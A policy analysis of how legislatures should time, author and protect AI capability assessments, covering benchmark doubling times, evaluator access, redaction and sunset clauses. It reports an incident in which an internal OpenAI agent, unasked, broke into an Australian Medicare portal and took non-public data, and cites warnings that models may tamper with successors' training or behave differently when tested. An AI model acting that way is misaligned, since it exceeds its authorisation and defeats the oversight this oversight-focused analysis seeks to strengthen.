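Cutting the lag by a month lowers the average age of the data by a month, twice as much as cutting the interval between reports by a month. So a yearly report with a short lag is slightly fresher, on average, than a quarterly report with a long one. The Congressional Research Service's list of the usual parts of a reporting clause includes a deadline and a frequency but no limit on the age of the data. Congress could add a limit in one sentence, for example by requiring that the newest evidence be no more than two months old on delivery.

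The formula also gives the longest reporting interval that legislators should accept. If they can tolerate a fourfold change, which is two doublings, then L + T must not exceed 2D. With D at three months and a one-month lag, they would need a report at least every five months, so even the twice-yearly audits in the original FRONTIER Act would be too infrequent. With a six-month lag, no schedule would be frequent enough, because the fourfold change would already have happened by the time each report arrived.

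These calculations assume a steady doubling time, which is reasonable over a year or so. Over the ten-year interval that Congress set for its catastrophic-risk assessment, they give growth of about a trillion times, which is not credible.

### What doubles every three months

The three-month figure comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models design experiments in AI research and learn from the results. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. It described its experiments in words, and a separate coding model, the same one every time, ran them on a single high-end chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

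They scored each model mainly on how efficiently it used the chip. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3. Among the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A legislature worried about AI speeding up its own development has good reason to watch this number, but it is uncertain. The 95 percent range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. For the yearly report with a six-month lag, growth by the time the report reaches its average age could therefore be anywhere from about 5 times to about 130 times. The problems were also tidier than most real research. They were quick to score and fitted on one chip, and the models did not have to decide which problems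 were worth solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure shows much slower growth. It compares the quality of a model's final result with the expert's and ignores how much computing the model used. On this measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. On a scale where the experts score 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 0.70 and Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. Over the same period, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold.

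With a doubling time of 14.6 months, a yearly report looks adequate. Even with a six-month lag, capability has grown about 1.8 times when the report is at its average age and 2.4 times just before the next one, nearly the same as for quarterly reports on the faster measure. Supporters and opponents of quarterly reports could therefore cite the same paper by quoting different doubling times. Legislators should decide which capability concerns them before they choose a schedule.

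Neither measure is about danger, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published one that comes closer in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone, measured by how long the task would take an expert, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be about 2.8 times as long by the time the yearly report reached its average age. The estimate predates most of the models behind the acceleration that Jaffe and Sherburn found, so the true pace may now be faster.

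### Progress in points per year

Some measures of progress rise by a number of points each year rather than doubling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests into one index. The best score on that index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026. At that rate, a yearly report whose findings are six months old at publication is 7 points behind when it comes out and 21 points behind just before the next one, or 14 points behind on average.

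The actual scores follow this pattern fairly closely. The best model scored 147.5 in June 2025, 155.1 in December 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. A report delivered in December 2025 using data collected only through June 2025 would have been almost 8 points behind on delivery and 15 points behind six months later.

It is hard to know how much 15 points matters. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI gave one 2024 model a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and placed every other model relative to those two. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a rise from 140 to 154 is not a 10 percent improvement in any useful sense.

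Legislators also can't directly compare a gain of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index with a doubling every three months, because a straight line on one scale can be exponential growth on another. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025, so 14 points a year amounts to about three doublings, or roughly eightfold growth. Epoch AI makes a similar conversion when it takes the logarithm of METR's task-length measure, which turns exponential growth into a nearly straight line.

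Another drawback of the index for recurring assessments is that Epoch AI recalculates it as new models and tests come in, which can move old scores by a few points. If a law named a particular score as a threshold, a model could cross it without having changed. Authors who use the index should publish recalculated scores for earlier models, so that readers don't compare figures from two versions of the scale.

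### Questions that can wait a year

Although AI capabilities can change within months, supporters of yearly reports reasonably argue that much of what a legislature needs to know changes more slowly.

California officials must advise every year on whether the state's definition of a frontier model still covers the right models. Their advice can go out of date, but a legislature may need most of a year to amend a statute, so quarterly advice would often arrive while legislators were still considering the previous quarter's.

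The government's own readiness also changes slowly. It includes whether officials have somewhere secure to test a dangerous model, whether anyone has decided who should take a company's call at night, and how a testing centre is staffed, which depends largely on its annual budget. A year-old report on these matters could still be mostly right.

Yearly totals of serious incidents can be more informative than quarterly ones. Suppose such incidents happen independently, four times a year on average. By chance alone, 37 percent of quarters would have no incidents and 26 percent would have two or more. A committee that received quarterly totals could easily mistake these swings for a trend.

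Some findings about capabilities also go out of date faster than others. If testers find that a model can break into a bank's network, that will still be true of the model next year, and newer models can probably do it too. But a finding that no model can do it may hold only until the next release. Testers therefore need to repeat a test much sooner after a reassuring result than after an alarming one. The Pentagon's model-assessment duty is weak in this respect because it sets one deadline, in January 2028, for every major system and every kind of finding.

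### The cost of reporting more often

Quarterly reporting requires four rounds of drafting and approval a year, which leaves less time for testing. Assessors may drop any question that takes longer than a quarter to answer, such as how a model affects the work of real attackers.

TasteVal suggests that creating a good test is expensive, but running it on a new model is cheap. Each problem took about 30 hours to design, and each human attempt cost an average of $9,123. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing. Jaffe and Sherburn ran it six times on each of seven problems (it refused the eighth), for a total of about $12,000. An agency could probably afford to repeat the same tests every quarter, but not to create new ones that often.

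Quarterly results can also be too noisy to compare. The 95 percent range for Opus 5.5's multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, a nearly fourfold spread, while the expected growth over a quarter is only twofold. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this range suggests, because every model faced the same problems and the errors in their scores tend to move in the same direction. Still, Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score. A quarterly report that called each new score progress or a slowdown would often be wrong.

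### Dates, triggers and short updates

A fixed reporting date is easy to check and makes officials report even when nothing dramatic has happened, but AI developers don't time their work around it. An independent panel of experts, backed by about 30 countries, stopped writing the first full *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model called o3, and the panel's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about them before publication in January 2025. The lag of less than two months was excellent for a report of that size, but still too long to keep the main text current.

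An event trigger avoids the wait for the next scheduled report. It suits notifications particularly well. The Congressional Research Service points out that legislators can then supervise an action as it happens and perhaps consult officials before it goes ahead. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that future AI provisions include milestone briefings like those in the Pentagon's model-assessment duty, because capabilities and risks can jump unexpectedly.

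The difficulty is choosing which event should trigger a report. Epoch AI's data include 12 models released in July 2026, so a report on every release would overwhelm the committee. None of those models set a new record on the index, so reporting only new records would have produced no reports that month. Over the 21 months to June 2026, it would have produced 13, or about one every seven weeks. That is manageable if the reports are short, but a model can be dangerous without setting a record on a general index. Requiring a report after a specific result, such as the first time a model passes a certain hacking test, would be more useful, provided that somebody runs the test promptly.

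When a report is due only when a trigger is met, legislators also can't tell whether the lack of a report means that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. With a fixed date, they can at least see that a report is missing.

The third design combines a full yearly report with short updates. The *International AI Safety Report* adopted this design although no law required it. Between the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026, the panel published two updates, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. Each covered a few matters that had changed, and the panel did not have to rewrite the rest.

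The UK institute's trends report instead separates testing from publication. The institute tested more than 30 models over about two years, often around the time of their release, and published the combined results once it had enough data to show a trend. A statute could copy this by requiring tests within a set time of each major release, quarterly publication of the scores and a yearly explanation of what they mean. It would also need to let the authors publish updates early. The pace that Jaffe and Sherburn measured went from a doubling every 14 months to one every three, which a legislature that had fixed the interval in early 2025 could not have known.

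Short updates, like any other report, could become empty. They are most likely to stay useful if the law sets a small number of tests in advance and requires only the results, rather than a new essay each time.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia can help compare these designs. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

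In its later email to the government, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He was more troubled that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

The government found out almost 12 weeks later. OpenAI apparently had no record of the incident for nearly eight of those weeks. Its security team had logged it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs. The company then took four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. On 10 September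 it emailed a public inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked once a day. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days later.

Suppose Australian law had required an assessment every 31 January, using data up to the previous 31 July. The breach happened before the cut-off, but OpenAI had not logged it by then, so the January 2027 report would have left it out. The next report, in January 2028, would have covered it more than 19 months after it happened. In practice the assessors would surely have added a note about such a well-known case, but they might not have done so for one that never made the news.

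With quarterly reporting and a one-month lag, the breach would have appeared in a report published on 31 October. That is a great improvement, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already announced it on 24 September.

When an event triggers a report, the result depends on when the deadline starts to run. OpenAI could not have met a 72-hour deadline that ran from the breach, because it did not know about the breach. If the deadline ran from discovery, the company would have had to report by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. If it ran from the end of the company's investigation, the law would have permitted roughly the delay that occurred. Legislators could also name the office that must receive the warning and require someone to watch for it day and night. These rules might have avoided most of the nine-day delay inside the government.

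An early warning would have contained very little. ABC News reported that even after the email, ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. A law would therefore also need to require a public body to send parliament its own assessment within, say, 30 days of the warning. Counting from the actual email, that assessment would have been due on 10 October. Parliament instead received almost 100 pages of correspondence on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for it.

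The yearly report is better suited to assessing the government's readiness. The inbox was probably as poor a place to send an urgent warning in January as it was in September. An assessment could have found this problem before the breach, and the finding would have stayed true however fast the models improved. A year later, officials could test whether a warning still took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

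A yearly report with short updates could use all of this. The company's warning would come first, the 30-day assessment would explain it, the October update would compare it with any similar incidents, and the yearly report would cover whether agencies had fixed the delays. But none of these schedules would have shortened the first eight weeks. The Australian government ordered an inquiry into why its own security agencies had missed the intrusion. OpenAI had the agent's logs all along but found the intrusion only when it went back through them.

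## Who writes the assessment and what they can see

Even a well-timed assessment depends on what its writers may inspect (access) and whether anyone else can alter, delay or block their findings (independence).

Assessors can be free to report their conclusions but lack the information they need, or the reverse. The researchers who challenged California's first inventory of automated systems were free to publish, but had only one-word answers from the state's data to examine. The climate scientist James Hansen worked for NASA and knew the research thoroughly, but in 1989 the White House budget office changed his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee to make his conclusions about global warming look less certain. Senators learned of the change because Hansen told them.

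### How the White House clears what agencies tell Congress

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, reviews much of what agencies send to Congress. Richardson (2019), in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, describes the two documents that set the rules. Circular A-19 covers proposed laws, testimony and agencies' views on bills. Circular A-11 covers the budget, and under it, officials who testify are not to volunteer personal opinions that conflict with the President's budget request.

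Under Circular A-19, an agency must submit its draft to the budget office before sending it to Congress. The budget office asks other agencies for comments and checks the text against the President's policy. This review can catch errors. For example, the Energy Department could correct a Commerce Department passage on AI and nuclear weapons. But the same process lets the White House remove a finding it dislikes, and Congress may never see the earlier draft.

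The circular mainly covers legislation, so an assessment that recommended a new law would need clearance, but a report that only listed test results might not.

### Reports that bypass the White House

Congress can exempt a report from this review with an independent-reporting requirement, a clause that lets an agency send information to Congress without White House approval. Richardson found more than forty of these clauses in federal law, the oldest from 1952. Congress passed many of them in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal damaged its trust in the President.

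The clauses vary in strength:

- A 1975 law on nursing programmes lets the budget office review the health secretary's report but not revise or delay it.
- A 1983 education law, since repealed, barred any review of certain reports outside the Department of Education.
- The Federal Aviation Administration must give Congress a copy of its legislative recommendations whenever it sends them to the budget office or the President.
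- Financial regulators can send testimony and recommendations without clearance if they state that the views are their own and not necessarily the President's.
- Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department after informing the Secretary of Defense.

If the law doesn't mention how a report is cleared, the usual clearance rules apply. For example, Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check the government's counterterrorism work and required it to report publicly, but the law that created the board doesn't protect those reports from review.

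The nursing clause is a good model for an AI assessment, because the budget office could still point out mistakes. But it would protect the report only from the White House. If CAISI wrote the assessment, the Commerce Secretary could rewrite it before it left the department. A rule that only CAISI's director may edit the findings would prevent that. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, already report to Congress in a similar way.

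### The constitutional dispute

Presidents have objected that the Constitution puts them in charge of the executive branch, so Congress should hear one position from it. In 1973 Senator Edmund Muskie proposed that every agency send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. Roy Ash, who ran the budget office, told him the executive should speak with "one voice". Muskie asked repeatedly whether this was a constitutional principle. Ash first cited a 1921 budget law, then said he was making a constitutional point, and finally left the question to the lawyers.

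The Justice Department wrote that the bill would invite constitutional conflicts, though Richardson thinks it is unclear whether the department considered the bill unconstitutional. Congress dropped the government-wide rule and kept adding exemptions for particular agencies.

Richardson defends most of these exemptions, arguing that the White House can still send Congress its own view: "The President can speak, he just can't speak alone." He sees a more serious problem with a rarer clause that requires the President's budget to include an agency's figures unchanged. Congress has used it only for fairly small bodies, such as the court that hears veterans' appeals.

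Pray writes that because Congress creates agencies, it may monitor them, but its oversight must have a legislative purpose and can't take over the executive's responsibilities. He considers a reporting requirement easy to defend if it clearly stays within those limits. The hard cases involve powers that are neither purely legislative nor purely executive.

By that reasoning, Congress could probably require unedited results from tests of AI models, since it needs the facts to write laws. It would have a weaker case for demanding the advice officials gave the President about using an AI weapon in a war. A clause requiring findings is therefore safer than one requiring recommendations or private deliberations.

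### Five possible authors

| Author | Expertise | What it can inspect | Who can remove the authors | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, such as CAISI | Testing AI models | What developers agree to share | The President or the Secretary | The agency, often after White House review |
| Intelligence body | Foreign programmes and threats | Secret intelligence, but little inside American companies | The President or the intelligence director | Intelligence officials |
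| Temporary commission | Whatever its members bring | Depends on the law that creates it | Depends on the law | Usually the commission |
| GAO | Auditing, with some scientists | Agency records, by legal right | Congress, not the President alone | The GAO, after agencies check for secrets |
| National Academies | Leading outside scientists | Public evidence and what others share | Nobody in government | The academies |

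Staff at an agency that tests models have the most relevant skills but little protection from their own leaders. Intelligence analysts also have little protection. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy, weeks after the council contradicted the President's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, an analyst asked to assess AI would know that an unwelcome finding could put their job at risk.

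A commission can be more independent, especially if congressional leaders choose most of its members. But it needs time to hire staff, and its members may come from the industry they are assessing. It is also a poor choice for a recurring assessment because it is temporary.

The GAO is the most independent of the government bodies. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and Congress can remove them but the President can't. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the GAO's head can't exercise executive power because Congress holds that power of removal. The GAO can therefore assess how dangerous AI models are, but Congress couldn't give it the power to block one.

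The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the government on science. Officials can't fire their experts, but they can stop paying for a study. In 2017 the Interior Department told the academies to halt a study it was funding on the health risks of living near surface coal mines in Appalachia. The administration's dismissal of the climate assessment's authors in 2025 had a similar effect. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the money for an AI assessment directly to its authors several years in advance.

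### Having the GAO check an agency's report

Congress can have CAISI write the assessment and the GAO review it, as it did with the aviation agency's strategy for its inspectors. The GAO could check whether the tests supported the conclusions, whether officials left out an unfavourable result, and whether anyone softened the findings between the first draft and the last.

This would combine CAISI's technical skill with the GAO's independence, but it wouldn't add much access. The GAO has a right to records that an agency holds, including information that a company supplied in confidence. If CAISI's staff had read a document on a company's computer and left it there, the GAO might be able to see only their notes. The law would need to require CAISI to keep the evidence or the company to show it to the GAO too.

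The review should also come after publication. A six-month review beforehand would add six months to the assessment's lag, and the Pentagon's slow handling of GAO drafts suggests the delay could easily be longer.

### The reporting duty that lasted until January 2025

For a little over a year, the US government required AI developers to report to it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model weights from theft, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities.

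The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. Supporters argued that the government needed to know whether American industry could supply AI for defence, and whether the models were safe enough to use. Critics replied that Congress had written the law to secure military supplies, not to monitor a commercial technology, but no court settled the dispute.

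In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had passed the underlying law but had never required a President to apply it to AI companies. An assessment that will run for years therefore needs a right of access to information in its own statute. Otherwise, a President could cut off the information behind a report that Congress still required.

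### What CAISI and the UK institute can demand

CAISI has no general power to make a developer hand over a model, though several bills would compel access. It depends on agreements with the companies, and the voluntary reviews the White House set up in June 2026 did not change that. The British government also created its AI Security Institute in 2023 without legal powers to demand access.

Testers can do a lot with a company's consent, as the UK institute's testing programme shows. CAISI doesn't need permission to examine a model whose weights are public, and in 2025 it downloaded and tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But when a company keeps a model on its own servers, the company decides whether testers can see it before release, how long they have, and whether they get a version without the usual safeguards.

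Testers may also need the software that surrounds a model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that better such software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An assessment of the model alone could therefore underestimate what it can do as an agent.

Weak access can damage an assessment's independence. For example, a company that grants access voluntarily may cooperate less after a critical report, so a government author who needs access again next year has a reason to be gentle this year, even if nobody in the White House edits the report.

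### Models that the public can't use

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies had found the unreleased models hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

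An assessment of public models would miss all of this. It would also be out of date by more than the time between testing and delivery. Suppose a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and an assessment of the public model arrives one month after testing. The assessment is then five months behind the company's best internal model when it arrives. If the relevant capability doubles every three months, that internal model is about 3.2 times as capable as the one the report describes.

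Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes other weaknesses of testing the final version of a model shortly before release. A company may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could cause harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, concludes that outside evaluators need roughly the same access as an employee.

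Four companies have shown that wider access is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the testing group METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But all four did so voluntarily, so a legislature could not count on companies granting the same access again.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

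In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. The two companies have carried out the idea differently.

| Arrangement | People and time | What evaluators can inspect | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, intended to be continuing | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff can | Findings, with no veto but with required redactions |
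| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Model alignment in training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | Reports, and an account of the limits on the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment tests after training | Its own conclusions about those tests |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. So it wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them. The company compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks.

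OpenAI also signed agreements with METR and with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on the scope of each assessment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, and in return the assessors have some freedom to describe those limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also set out the terms before the work began.

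These arrangements offer less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge. A six-week review can answer a narrow question well, but it can't show whether a company's practices get worse after it ends.

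Gyges (2026) criticizes the arrangement that gives METR broader access at Anthropic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The comparison with banking overstates METR's power, because bank examiners have legal authority that METR lacks. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some opponents also attack evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good.

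The companies choose who examines them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators work. That might prevent leaks, but it could discourage staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators.

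A law could keep this access but have a public body choose and pay the evaluators, prevent the company from ending the visit, and have someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some secrecy is necessary. A report that explained how a model had helped design a pathogen could teach readers to do the same. Details of a software flaw are dangerous until someone fixes it. Companies also share more if they trust officials not to pass their training methods to competitors.

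When a company can redact the evidence, readers have to trust conclusions they can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR states that the company could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the set categories that EconoTimes describes.

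Companies have a good reason to keep evidence about how fast they are improving their models secret, because it is also evidence about how to improve them. Secrecy will therefore be greatest on one of the questions legislators most need answered. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who haven't seen it can't offer a better one.

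A small difference in wording between the public and private versions of a report can change what readers take from it. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a legislator would probably have taken it to mean well below two.

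In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Only an evaluator with the private report could have made that argument with much confidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that secrecy is especially harmful now because researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts against accepted standards, but AI researchers are still working out what their standards should be. They can't do that well if only a few evaluators see the evidence.

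### A public report with a classified annex

Suppose testers find that a model can break into 6 of 20 practice networks without expert help. The public report could give that result, the previous year's result, how confident the testers are and what they recommend. A classified annex would name the software flaws and describe how the model used them.

Members of the relevant committees could read the classified annex, but most of their staff and the outside experts members might want to consult could not. A finding that appears only in the annex will therefore get less scrutiny and can't create public pressure. Because the executive branch decides what to classify, officials could also hide an embarrassing result in the annex even if Congress had stopped them from editing it.

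Trade secrets need separate treatment because the government classifies information to protect national security, and a company's training method doesn't qualify just because it would be valuable to competitors. Congress could require a second restricted annex for commercial information, with its own rules about who may read it.

Both annexes could use a safeguard like the one in METR's reports. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. A statute could require the public report to disclose the same about every omission, along with the type of reason for it, such as a weapons risk or a trade secret. The GAO could then examine a sample of the omissions to check whether the stated reasons were true.

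## Whether reporting duties should expire

Old reporting duties pile up because each one continues until a new law ends it. A sunset clause ends a duty on a set date unless Congress votes to renew it. Supporters expect sunsets to clear away reports that nobody wants and to make legislators review the ones they do want before renewing them.

McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, explains that a sunset law typically combines an end date with a procedure for reviewing past performance. Most experience with these laws comes from American states, which applied them to whole agencies. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. By 1990, 12 of them had stopped using it because the reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, and fewer agencies closed than expected. The reviews still led to many changes in how agencies worked. The states most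 satisfied with the process had mostly given up on closing agencies and had assigned enough staff to the reviews.

### The 1995 sunset

Congress set an end date for many of the reports it receives in the *Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995*. The act covered a list of reports that the House Clerk had drawn up in January 1993. The duty to send Congress any "annual, semiannual, or other regular periodic report" on that list would end four years after enactment, in December 1999. Congress later moved the date to 15 May 2000. One-time reports and reports triggered by events continued, as did duties that were not on the Clerk's list. The act also exempted reports required by two laws on inspectors general and agency finances, and by 32 other provisions, most of them about foreign affairs.

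This was an end date without a review procedure. Congress gave its members four years to save the reports they needed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamination of Agency Reporting Requirements*, at least 13 laws between 1999 and 2008 restored reports. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Congressional information* section show that only four of those laws passed before the May 2000 date, so most came after the duties had ended.

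The expiry of reporting duties was also untidy. In December 2000 Congress exempted from expiry reports under "any other law relating to the budget", because a Senate committee thought it impractical to search the Clerk's list for all of them. A law of March 2004 exempted reports under five provisions of the Social Security Act, including the trustees' yearly reports on the finances of Social Security and Medicare. The trustees had kept publishing during the almost four years when the law did not require it. Congress had apparently forgotten that it had already exempted one of the five provisions, on disability reviews, in December 2000.

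Some agencies stopped reporting once the law no longer required it. A federal interagency committee that coordinates oil spill research had to report every two years until the sunset ended the requirement. Congress restored the requirement 30 months later, but the committee never produced a report for 1999–2000. A 1998 Senate bill had listed the report for elimination, so either Congress changed its mind or the people who valued the report hadn't noticed the bill.

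The sunset did improve at least one report. In May 2000 it ended the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly reporting duty, including the outdated money-supply ranges. When Congress wrote a new reporting duty that December, it left the ranges out.

### What the 1998 Act removed

The 1995 Act also required the President to list the reports he considered unnecessary or wasteful, and his budget for 1997 named more than 400. Senators John McCain and Carl Levin sent the list to the leaders of the relevant committees. The leaders' objections cut it to 187, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Federal Reports Elimination Act of 1998* (1998). The version that became law in November 1998 ended 120 reports and modified 11. That was nearly a third of the President's list, according to Analytical Perspectives' *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress*.

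The Congressional Budget Office expected the Senate bill to save only about $1 million in the first year and less than $500,000 a year after that, since the 1995 sunset was going to end most of the reports anyway. It also found that agencies already did little or no work on about 90 percent of the reports in the bill. Critics who put the cost of mandated reports in the hundreds of millions of dollars were counting reports that agencies actually wrote.

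These laws did remove defunct reports, though mostly ones that had cost almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how many duties the 1995 sunset ended, how many of those duties agencies had been carrying out, or how many Congress later restored. The evidence that a sunset makes Congress review active reports is even weaker, because Congress revived many of them late and in bulk.

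### The Pentagon's reports

Congress tried again with the Defense Department in the defence act for fiscal year 2016, which ordered the department to list every report that past defence acts required of it and set the listed duties to end on 25 November 2017. This time Congress sorted the list before that date. The next year's act let some duties end on schedule, kept others until 31 December 2021, and permanently removed a few from the list.

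Congress asked the Section 809 Panel, a group of experts, to simplify the Defense Department's rules for buying weapons and services. The panel's *Recommendation 24* (2018) counted 29 required reports on such purchases that ended in 2017 and 28 more that were due to end in 2021. The panel reviewed each of the 28 and recommended ending most of them.

It is unclear how many reporting duties ended in 2021. CustomsMobile's *Termination of Reporting Requirements* reproduces a legal note recording one that ended on 31 December. Congress was more cautious with the Selected Acquisition Reports, which cover more than $2 trillion worth of major weapons and have revealed large cost overruns. A separate law was due to end these reports after fiscal year 2021. Roll Call's *Congress extends deadline to replace Pentagon oversight reports* (2021) describes how Congress delayed the termination by two years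 while the Pentagon worked on a replacement.

This was closer to the review that supporters of sunsets want, and the postponement avoided a gap like the one in the oil-spill reports. But it did nothing about new duties, and the department was receiving far more of them in 2020 than in 2000. The Section 809 Panel's *Recommendation 23* (2018) proposed a repeating sunset instead. Every Pentagon reporting duty, old or new, would end after five years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would send Congress a yearly list of those about to expire. The panel conceded that sunsets work only to the extent that Congress is willing to uphold them.

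### Asking agencies what to cut

A 2010 law on government performance requires each agency to list its reports to Congress every year, pick out those that are outdated or duplicate others, and ask the committees that receive them whether they are still useful. The White House budget office reviews and publishes the list of reports that agencies nominate for elimination, but a reporting duty ends only if Congress passes a law to repeal it.

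GAO's *Federal Reports* (2017) found that the budget office had published lists of proposals to end or change required reports in only three years, 2012, 2014 and 2016. The lists contained 523 new proposals, 72 percent of them to end a report. A 2014 law ended or modified 51 reporting duties, 34 of which had come through this process. That is a low yield, even though some of the other proposals came too late for the law. Congressional staff who spoke to GAO didn't know the lists were online.

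The quality of the nominations varied a lot. Some agencies gave several sentences of reasons, and others gave a single word, such as "unfunded". Customs and Border Protection made a good case against its report on dog and cat fur because it had found one violation in five years. In the first round, each agency had to nominate at least 10 percent of its reports. If an agency had too few outdated reports, the budget office appeared to tell it to fill the quota with the useful reports that had the lowest net benefit. Eighteen of the 35 agencies still nominated less than 10 percent.

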